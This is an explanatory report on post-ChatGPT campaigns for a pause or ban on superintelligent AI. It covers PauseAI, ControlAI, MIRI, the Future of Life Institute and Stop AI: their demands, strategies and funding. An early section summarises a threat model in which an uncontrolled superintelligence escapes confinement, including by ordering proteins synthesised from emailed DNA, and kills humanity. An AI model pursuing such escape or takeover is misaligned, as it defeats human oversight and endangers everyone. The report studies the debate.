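# Public campaigns on AI extinction risk since ChatGPT: organisations, methods and measured effects

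## How AI extinction risk became a subject of public campaigns

Until 2023, mostly specialists discussed whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Since then, a small group of organisations has argued to the general public, and to lawmakers with no background in computing, that it could. The best known are PauseAI, a network of local protest groups; ControlAI, which works mainly through lawmakers and the media; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They want governments to stop companies from building AI systems far more capable than people, at least until someone can show that such systems are safe. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI.

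### The argument for extinction risk

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Nobody has built one, but several companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match the best humans at almost any task. The campaigners worry about what comes after AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, set out the reasoning for general readers in TIME in March 2023. It does not require a machine that is conscious or hates people. Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting huge arrays of numbers until the output is good. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will try to do, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knows how to make such a system care about human life. A system that pursues some other goal very effectively, and lacks that care, has no reason to spare people, whose atoms it could use for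 something else. People could not expect to win a fight against it, and Yudkowsky compared them to a ten-year-old playing a top chess program. He thought that keeping the system inside a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure of this kind to learn from it.

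The risk depends largely on whether researchers can work out how to control such systems before companies build them. Yudkowsky accepted that control is possible in principle but guessed that it could take thirty years or more to achieve. He thought the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. By contrast, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and noted that some experts think it will never happen. ControlAI claims less than Yudkowsky does. It argues in *About Us* only that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and that building it would therefore put the species at risk. This weaker claim may be enough for a campaign, because a lawmaker who puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent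 can still vote for a ban.

### The years before ChatGPT

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and Business Insider dates his work on AGI to 2001. According to the 2025 New York Times article *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, he spent two decades warning anyone who would listen about AI. The physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, in 2014.

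Few people outside the field listened, and hardly anyone was trying to reach them. AI safety researchers traditionally worked with AI companies, research centres and think tanks to influence safety procedures and government policy, which UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) calls the insider approach. They were also cautious about campaigning because they worried they wouldn't be taken seriously.

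Yudkowsky's TIME article contains an early argument for taking extinction risk to the public. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the risk, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI, then. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to people in the industry. His evidence was anecdotal, but the later campaigns rest on much the same expectation about how the public will react. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the conversation easier to start, since anyone with a web browser could now try a capable AI system.

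### The events of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, in mid-March 2023. Within about two weeks, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check.

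The institute's website dates the letter to 22 March. Newspapers reported it on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later rose to 31,810. The early figures need some care, because the text leaked before its release date and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute acknowledged this in Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it also answered the main objections. Critics had complained that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning, and the institute replied that the amount of computation used in training is a reasonable proxy for power. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

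The letter was not much of a public campaign. Its demand was directed at what the institute called "a very small pool of actors", and ordinary readers could only add their names. But it gave campaigners a demand short enough for a placard. In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who had put his job on hold over AI risk, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the letter inspired the group's name. The Future of Life Institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder.

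Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter. In a TIME article published on 29 March, the day the letter made the news, he wrote that a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large clusters of specialised chips used to train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use, lowering the cap as training methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

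That last proposal drew so much anger that he added two notes within days. He explained that he meant states should carry out a conventional strike even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, not that they should launch a nuclear first strike. He also distinguished the lawful force behind any treaty from private violence, which he rejected. The article helped campaigners by presenting an indefinite halt, with extinction as the stated reason, to the readers of a general magazine, and by making a six-month pause look moderate in comparison. But it also gave opponents the airstrike passage to use against them.

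PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. On the event page, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, particularly the European Union, to hold a summit on AI risks and to pause development until they were prepared.

A week later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Who signed it mattered more than how it was worded. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023),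 said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the organisers hoped to open up discussion. Their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, referred to the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can put forward in politics without seeming absurd.

From then on, when critics dismissed extinction risk as science fiction, campaigners could quote the people who ran the AI companies. However, the statement contained no demands, so those people could sign it and continue building AI.

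The sentence was soon used in politics. On 26 October 2023 Sunak read it out in full and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when the biggest developers themselves warn of such risks. He did not mention protests, and his plans were quite different from what PauseAI wanted. He told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, promised that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models.

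The summit that PauseAI had asked for took place the following week at Bletchley Park. In a press release, the UK Government (2023) announced a "world-first agreement" among the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentions problems of control, but it does not use the word "extinction" or mention a pause. The governments agreed to study the risks together and to encourage testing and transparency by developers.

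After the Bletchley Park summit, campaigners could cite a declaration in which both the United States and China had accepted that the most advanced AI might do catastrophic harm. The summits also gave them occasions to campaign. PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park and, according to its *About Us* page, at the time of the later summits in Seoul and France. ControlAI hired a blimp to fly over the Bletchley summit.

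### The organisations and their audiences

A public-facing organisation asks people whose work is not AI to sign a letter, write to a representative or march, or, if they are lawmakers, to back a statement or a bill. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was public but didn't ask readers to do anything. MIRI was a research institute for most of its history and has fit this description only since its recent change of strategy.

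ControlAI belongs with the public campaigns, although it is hard to classify. It briefs politicians who are mostly generalists, asks them to take a position in public, and advertises to their voters. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in Transformer, a newsletter whose publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute, describes ControlAI's strategy as more of an "inside game" because it holds no demonstrations. PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, also class ControlAI and MIRI as reformers who work within institutions, and PauseAI as the organiser of citizens.

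| Organisation | Founding | Demand and main method |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. | It demands a treaty that pauses the development of the most powerful general AI, and its local groups hold lawful protests and contact politicians. |
| ControlAI | It began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, with Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive. | It demands a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence, and it briefs lawmakers, drafts bills and runs media campaigns. |
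| MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. | It demands an international agreement that halts work towards superintelligence, and it makes the case in policy drafts and a mass-market book. |
| Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn were among its founders in 2014. | It asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, and it organises open letters and funds other groups. |
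| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded it in 2024. | It demands a permanent global ban, and it uses non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. |

PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own approach. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

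### Regulation, pause and prohibition

Ordinary safety regulation lets companies keep developing more powerful AI if they meet certain conditions. Apart from the pause, much of what the 2023 open letter called for is regulation of this kind: audits, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and new authorities to oversee large computing facilities. The governments at the Bletchley summit also kept to this approach, but asked less of developers. Sunak doubted that it was time even for regulation, because he thought nobody could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

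Campaigners for a pause start from the same ignorance and conclude that developers should stop building more powerful general AI until it can be shown to be safe. In its proposal of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) set the limit at GPT-4. The pause would cover any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt. Because no country can be expected to hold back alone for long, all members of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would approve large training runs. The pause would end only when developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under strong democratic control, which PauseAI accepts may never happen.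 In their more recent account, da Rui and Fournes describe the demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", without the technical thresholds.

A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, which does not yet exist. In its simplest form, it leaves companies free to improve their systems up to that point. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a new federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Others in industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced development at the time (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

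A prohibition need not be permanent. The one that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025 could be lifted once there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. Those conditions are close to PauseAI's. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, but accounts of its scope differ. UnHerd reports that it covers AGI as well, while the group's own statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, mentions only superintelligence. The difference is large, because a ban on AGI would restrict development much earlier.

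A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply because developers may not know when they are about to create it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because of the uncertainty about when superintelligence would emerge, the agreement would in effect stop all work that advances general AI, and MIRI expects that this pause could last for decades.

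## How the campaigns expect to succeed

Only governments can ban or pause AI development worldwide, and several would have to act together. The organisations that want this are small, so each has had to explain how its briefings, marches or books could bring it about. Campaigners use the term "theory of change" for this explanation of the steps from an organisation's activities to the outcome it wants. The organisations differ most in what they think is missing at present.

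### ControlAI: nobody has told them

ControlAI thinks the obstacle is that people don't know about the risk. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain its reasoning in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They say most of the lawmakers and journalists they meet have never heard anyone explain extinction risk in plain terms. They blame the experts, many of whom worry in private but use softer words in public. In their experience, ordinary people find the danger intuitive, and a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support.

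The next step is to bring this awareness into government. The executive branch is responsible for treaties, but the campaigns believe it seldom takes a bold position on its own. Officials respond to what their colleagues and families talk about, to the news, to legislators and to the next election. If enough of these influences favour a ban, it can become a national priority.

The campaigns need public awareness to be widespread, because a government can ignore a demand from one small faction. They also need that awareness to be about extinction specifically. A country that adopted a ban would give up economic and military advantages, so officials will be tempted by half-measures. Miotti and colleagues think that only people who believe their survival is at stake will keep rejecting half-measures, so a general dislike of AI would not be enough. They cite environmentalism as a warning, because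 they think it won enormous attention but took up too many causes to get good policy.

The last step, as Andrea Miotti (2026) describes it in a summary of ControlAI's results, is a coalition of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. They would enforce a ban with inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring, as states already do to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If China stayed out, the members would need enough power to deter it. ControlAI concentrates on the G7 because it considers these the most powerful countries that campaigners can influence democratically.

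ControlAI sets intermediate goals that it can count. At the end of a briefing, its staff ask the lawmaker to support the campaign statement by name, because they expect each public supporter to make it easier for the next to sign. They also count the speeches and articles in which lawmakers they have briefed mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. However, a lawmaker can sign the statement without accepting ControlAI's main demand, because it asks the British government for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and not for a prohibition.

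The campaigns' strategy depends most on awareness leading to government action. ControlAI has plenty of evidence that lawmakers will sign after a briefing, but much less evidence that an informed government will make large sacrifices. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that barriers remain, including the need to make the issue one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries. They also concede that no academic research supports their expectation that people who see the message repeatedly will become more likely to vote on the issue.

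Britain is the best place to test ControlAI's theory, since the group has worked there longest and Miotti named 2026 as the year to turn momentum there into policy. It would be strong evidence against the theory if most British lawmakers had heard the case and most voters knew of it, but the government still would not make any real sacrifice to prevent superintelligence. Evidence against it could come sooner if lawmakers who signed the statement declined to vote for a binding measure.

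### PauseAI: they have no reason to act

PauseAI expects ControlAI's plan to fail just after the briefing. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI expert convincing a member of the European Parliament, who then does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and the voters who write to her are concerned with other issues. She has no constituency for this one, meaning voters who care about it and are organised enough for politicians to see and count them.

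Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. Fund managers keep their clients if they lose money in a year when everyone does, but go out of business if they lose alone. Politicians who speak up early about AI risk are likewise taking a chance alone, and a visible movement would mean that others took it with them.

On this account, a pause needs five conditions:

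1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing a treaty;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI claims to supply the first, third and fifth, and mostly leaves the others to experts and policy organisations. The fifth draws on the activists Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's regular members. Such moments are short, and PauseAI believes only a movement that already exists can use one.

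Da Rui and Fournes base their division of labour on the work of the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and make concern about it seem normal. PauseAI includes science communicators and experts such as Hinton and Bengio in this group. Reformers, such as ControlAI and MIRI, draft policy and brief officials. Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents organise the citizens, and PauseAI claims this role for itself. It accepts that its protests make it look like a rebel, but says it holds them to show how large and serious its constituency is. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb. It does not show that a movement with all four roles filled will succeed.

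The campaigns base their view of what politicians notice on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who named four signals: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI expects mass letters to convey the last three, because a representative will see how many people wrote, that they all want the same thing and that they cared enough to write. It expects experienced volunteers to show worthiness when they meet politicians in person. However, PauseAI also gives supporters a tool that sends a personalised email in under a minute. An email that takes so little effort adds to the numbers but shows little commitment, and a politician's staff may well discount it.

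The hardest step in this chain is turning private worry into lasting organisation. PauseAI's best evidence on this comes from the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in the American South. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, and much less in the strength of their conviction. If AI campaigns work the same way, advertising can convince many people who never act. PauseAI therefore trains organisers who train other organisers, and relies on volunteers to recruit people who already trust them.

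PauseAI's claim to the third condition is the hardest to accept. The frontier companies are in the United States and China, but PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate body that PauseAI has since disendorsed (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). A reader of da Rui and Fournes who otherwise liked their strategy gave PauseAI's limited reach in those countries as the main reason for not donating. Volunteers from Australia answered that a country on good terms with both powers can press for a treaty, and that a proposal from outside the rivalry looks less like surrender. That is possible, but it is a less direct way to influence the two powers.

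It would count against PauseAI's theory if lawmakers with an active local chapter voted no differently from similar lawmakers without one, or if an alarming AI event led to no lasting increase in membership.

### Awareness or incentives

PauseAI's main evidence in this dispute comes from Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, she agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes also give a stronger version of what appears to be the same conversation, in which she said she could not act without that support. In either version, this is only one case, and politicians often ask campaigners for more public support as a polite way to avoid making a commitment. An Australian volunteer says in the comments that a politician's staffer told her no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, although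 polls showed that most people were worried about it.

Other evidence favours ControlAI's approach. At the same Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on development, although no large group of the public had asked him to. Another Australian volunteer, a maths teacher with no connections, reports that writing to politicians and meeting them individually gradually changes their thinking. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cited the American government's ban on Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, which came without any visible public pressure.

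Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to claim that politicians never act without a constituency. He made the narrower claim that a binding, lasting and international pause needs one. Such a pause would conflict with powerful interests for years, whereas one executive can impose a ban overnight and the next can lift it just as fast. The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because no government has yet agreed to a pause of that kind. Da Rui and Fournes mention that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency for it, but they reply that AI has far more money and power behind it.

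In practice, ControlAI's and PauseAI's approaches overlap. ControlAI asks its subscribers to email and call their lawmakers, hoping to create pressure from constituents. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* web page describes the core issue PauseAI wants to solve as "a lack of information" among politicians, together with a failure to take the danger in emotionally. The page adds that even well-informed politicians might refuse to slow AI down in their own country.

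The campaigns therefore disagree about whether lawmakers' lack of information or the lack of pressure from voters matters more when a vote carries political risk. The signatures ControlAI has collected from lawmakers can't settle this, because signing a statement carries very little risk. A recorded vote on a measure that AI companies oppose would be a better test, especially if researchers could compare lawmakers who had only received a briefing with those who had also heard from organised voters.

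### What PauseAI fears

PauseAI has published a list, by Da Rui and Fournes, of ways its movement could fail or do harm. The list gives an early warning sign and a safeguard for each.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "West pauses, China wins": the movement looks Western and one-sided, and so feeds the race. | Others quote PauseAI's material to support the race. | It asks only for a binding international treaty and plans a presence in Asia. | Yes |
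| People take the movement to be against technology. | Journalists call it Luddite, or supporters describe themselves that way. | It keeps to a positive demand and away from general anti-AI feeling. | Yes, but slowly |
| Newcomers or outside interests pull it off its mission. | Chapters depart from the core values or message. | Chapters accept a charter, and the centre can withdraw the right to use the name. | Yes, by design |
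| Violent or law-breaking groups attach themselves to it. | Any group in or near the movement advocates or uses violence. | It publicly breaks with them and refuses alliances. | Only if it acts fast |
| It takes money or attention from better work. | This is hard to observe directly. | It looks for new donors and would shrink, merge or hand work over. | Yes |

Drift away from extinction is the most immediate of these. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. According to one person who marched in London in February 2026, PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction. PauseAI partly encourages this, since its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses unemployment to introduce the larger subject. As a result, it may attract supporters who would leave once they had won protection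 for jobs. ControlAI takes the opposite approach, and Miotti and colleagues would count it as a failure if their staff spent time on job losses. This turns away people who might have come to care about extinction later.

Some readers worry more about capture than drift. One relayed the argument that a mass movement creates a "blob" of political will that industry can take over, as critics say the railways took over their US regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Da Rui accepted that PauseAI has to show its plan is robust. She replied that a precise demand makes tampering easier to notice, and that members who belong to a real community are harder to mislead.

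A charter gives a group less protection against the reputational damage from violence, because the public may not distinguish between groups. PauseAI expects that violence by even an adjacent group would damage it. Goldman reports that callers told police one of Stop AI's founders, formerly of PauseAI, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI has promised never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

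### PauseAI UK's two scenarios

PauseAI UK has described in more detail what success might look like. In its first scenario, it becomes an interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, modelled on the American sugar lobby, which could keep a politician's phone ringing for weeks. About twenty volunteers in each constituency write to their MP and attend meetings together, though covering all 650 constituencies would take about 13,000 volunteers. Any politician who works on AI policy promptly receives PauseAI's view of it. After an alarming AI incident, volunteers urge every major newspaper to mention a global pause, and protesters follow the prime minister from event to event until negotiations begin.

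The second scenario is a mass movement. Protests keep doubling in size every seven months until a serious but survivable AI accident frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK calls a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister has to commit to opening talks on a treaty.

The chapter assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before starting to worry, and that progress in AI will provide enough for more and more people. It therefore doesn't expect to do most of the persuading itself, and sees its job as giving people a group to join once they are worried. It considers Britain a good base because the country has important AI laboratories and has already hosted an AI summit.

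The mass-march scenario depends mostly on the accident. If turnout doubled every seven months from the 300 or so people who marched in February 2026, it would reach only about 10,000 in early 2029, so the accident would have to multiply it a hundredfold. A commenter who made this calculation also asked whether such a march would happen without PauseAI. The chapter's organiser replied that a government would probably respond after an accident of that size, which is reasonable, but the same accident might prompt the government to act without any march. The interest-group scenario depends less on luck and more on whether volunteers stay. Both scenarios would be weaker if public worry about AI kept rising while the number of active volunteers did not, or if crowds stayed small after a serious accident.

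### MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Stop AI

MIRI hopes to convince governments of the extinction risk so that they agree to a treaty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case for the risk, and MIRI's draft treaty gives governments that accept it a starting point. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and is meant to guide research and policy in the meantime. The plan therefore depends on people in power believing the argument and acting on it. In a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the first version of ControlAI's post, Yudkowsky said he had been pleasantly surprised to find some politicians far more sensible than he once expected. Miotti and colleagues admire the book but doubt that anyone can build a campaign on such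 successes, because "you can't publish a book every week". The clearest evidence against MIRI's plan would be if leaders in Washington or Beijing accepted its argument and continued the race anyway.

The Future of Life Institute has relied on well-known signatories to draw attention to the danger. Its 2023 letter did so but did not bring about the six-month pause it called for. Unlike that letter, its 2025 call for a prohibition does not depend on the companies' consent, but it still needs famous signatories to influence people who have not signed. ControlAI has found that lawmakers care little about an expert who signed a statement once, since someone who expected human extinction would surely mention it more often. Miotti and colleagues add that a statement brings brief coverage and needs a sustained campaign behind it. If the list of signatories kept growing but no government adopted the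 demand, the institute's theory would look weak.

Stop AI has the simplest plan. Its proposed ban covers AGI, and it also wants existing general-purpose models as capable as GPT-4 destroyed. It would use peaceful civil disobedience to spread its message until 3.5 per cent of the American population, or about 12 million people, had joined active protest. It believes the movement could then stop AI development in the United States, after which it would help people in China and Russia to resist their own governments. The 3.5 per cent figure comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns to overthrow governments, so the plan depends on the figure also applying to campaigns to change policy.

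Stop AI's second precedent is Just Stop Oil, the British group that blocked roads and company entrances. UnHerd identifies Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion as among the models for Stop AI's tactics. Stop AI credits Just Stop Oil with ending new British oil and gas licences, but offers no evidence that the blockades caused the decision, which came after a change of government. Stop AI has also claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One of its organisers made a more modest claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). He saw a barricade as a persistent nuisance to OpenAI that draws public attention, after which many other communities would have to act together.

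A critic in the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* thinks it is too early for AI campaigns to borrow from climate activism. The critic argues that climate protesters had a scientific consensus behind them, and that without one a blockade only makes people look like caricature doomsayers. This criticism applies more to Stop AI than to PauseAI, which does not blockade offices. According to a figure PauseAI cites, 86 per cent of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important, but a researcher can believe that and still oppose a pause. If blockades became larger and more frequent while support for a ban stayed flat or fell, that would be evidence against Stop AI's theory.

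### Whether everyone wants the same thing

Most of these plans assume that people who understand the danger will want to stop it. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* thought this was the basic error in ControlAI's plan. The reader argued that AI gives power to whoever controls it, so people at the top will want it even when they know the risk. Elon Musk, for example, helped start OpenAI because he was worried about extinction. The reader also thought that governments only dimly realise AI could be a superweapon, and that a campaign that makes them understand this may start an arms race. The reader saw the politics of AI as a conflict between elites and everyone else, in which a movement can do good only if it is strong enough to overrule the elites.

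ControlAI replies that almost nobody wants to die. If superintelligence kills everyone, it kills the rich and the powerful too, so a president has the same reason to prevent it as a voter. Miotti and colleagues believe that only an extreme minority would still take the risk after thinking it through, and they expect rival countries to share this interest. In the discussion, ControlAI also disputed the historical examples. It said that Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, and Dario Amodei, a researcher, had each just gone on doing his job, whereas many more people have a say in a democratic government's decisions, which should favour caution. The reader was not convinced, objecting that a politician's job is to get power. When somebody else said that politics had worked reasonably well to limit atomic weapons, another commenter replied that politics had also created them.

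Another reply from ControlAI's side was that campaigners must pursue mass awareness whatever the odds, because its author had never seen a plan for a robust ban without it. This shows at most that awareness is necessary, since governments that became aware could still choose a race before they chose a ban.

The argument that nobody wants to die is strongest if extinction is close to certain. A leader who puts the risk at 5 per cent, and thinks a rival is much more likely than that to gain a decisive weapon, might choose to race without wanting to die. ControlAI therefore has to convince governments that the risk is large and does not depend on who builds the system first. The heads of the leading AI companies are an awkward case for ControlAI, since they signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and kept building AI. They may well belong to the extreme minority ControlAI describes, but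 they make many of the important decisions. Da Rui and Fournes do not expect to persuade people who are willing to gamble with everyone's lives, and want a treaty that binds such people whether or not they agree.

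## Money and staff

The campaigns disagree about what holds governments back, but most say they could do more with more money. Many of the public figures on their finances come from fundraising appeals, in which campaigns have reason to look both thrifty and in need. Da Rui and Fournes gave PauseAI's figures in mid-2026, and Miotti and colleagues gave some of ControlAI's in April 2026, when they asked for $50 million a year. The clearest figure for PauseAI US is a $200,000 grant reported in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* records the largest gift, $665.8 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It is a weaker source, a profile that compiles information from elsewhere.

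| Organisation | Income or spending | Staff | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Spent under $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | An executive team and several country organisers; total not confirmed | Future of Life Institute (largest) |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 grant published in May 2026; total not confirmed | 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| ControlAI | Undisclosed in its funding request | 9 to 15 in 2025 and early 2026 | Undisclosed in its funding request |
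| MIRI | No confirmed recent figure | No confirmed recent figure | No confirmed recent figure |
| Future of Life Institute | $665.8 million gift in 2021; more than $25 million given out in grants | No confirmed recent figure | Vitalik Buterin |

If these figures are right, Buterin's single gift was more than a thousand times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

### PauseAI's shortage

PauseAI's spending works out at less than $200,000 a year. That figure understates the work done, because much of it was unpaid. Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years, and Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, volunteered for two and a half years before he drew a salary. In an appeal for 2026, PauseAI asked for €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month each, so that they could work more than a few hours at weekends.

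PauseAI's costs rose after it changed its leadership in December 2025 and hired an executive team. Da Rui and Fournes now estimate that it needs $300,000 a year to survive, which would keep that team running and pay for two training conferences. With about $1 million, PauseAI could add an operations director, a policy director, a fundraiser and two regional organisers, and start chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, it would have five regional organisers and run its first paid advertising. Fournes gives no calculation but is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

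PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026, and it is unclear whether it found enough to carry on as planned. Grassroots groups were still short of money in late November, when Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described them as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Vael Gates founded one such group and so is not a neutral source, but points out that it takes time to move money and more time to turn it into work, so a grant that arrives after an alarming AI incident may be too late to help a group respond.

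The national chapters now have to raise their own money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and the global organisation paid all of this until mid-2026. PauseAI France has gone furthest towards independence. It has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff.

Much of the money offered to PauseAI UK comes from people who want to stay anonymous. Some work for AI companies and fear their employers, and others also support think tanks that do not want to be associated with protesters. The chapter accepts such gifts if its board knows who the donor is. Anyone giving more than £10,000 must explain where the money came from and declare any major financial interests in AI, because an investor might, for example, pay for protests against a competitor. This is a sensible check, but outsiders have to trust the board, which includes Miller.

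ControlAI, by contrast, invites individuals to give $100,000 or more and is not set up to take small donations. This reduces administrative work, but it also means ControlAI lacks the many small donors it could cite to lawmakers as evidence of public concern.

### ControlAI's request for $50 million a year

ControlAI is very small and wants to grow quickly. For most of the five months before its funding request, one person did nearly all its work with the US Congress, and another, with no previous experience in policy, covered Canada. Miotti and colleagues take this as evidence that they can train ordinary recruits and don't need to find rare talent. They describe what they would do with $50 million a year and with $500 million a year.

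| Work | At $50 million a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | About 18 full-time advocates | Two or three times the US advocacy staff, including people with strong political networks |
| US state legislatures | About 6 staff | No separate figure |
| Other countries | More than triple the present UK effort, and match the present one in the rest of the G7 and the EU | No separate figure |
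| Advertising | $16 million for advertising space and about 6 marketing staff | Enough to reach every American at least a dozen times, and about 20 marketing staff |
| Journalists and other public figures | One team for the English-speaking countries | A team for each of the most important groups, and work in other major cultural regions |

The smaller budget would also pay for legal drafting and for organisers to support local volunteers. A further $5 million would fund at least one advocate in many more countries, including almost all of the G20.

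Miotti and colleagues itemise only about a third of the $50 million budget: $16 million for advertising space and roughly $1 million for six marketing staff at $100,000 to $200,000 each. They mention pay of about $350,000 for principal staff but don't say how many there would be, and they give no totals for advocates, lawyers or organisers. They also say the overall budget could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. It is unclear whether the $16 million covers all advertising or just the 60 per cent they would spend in the United States. If it covers only the American share, advertising would cost about $27 million, more than half of the budget.

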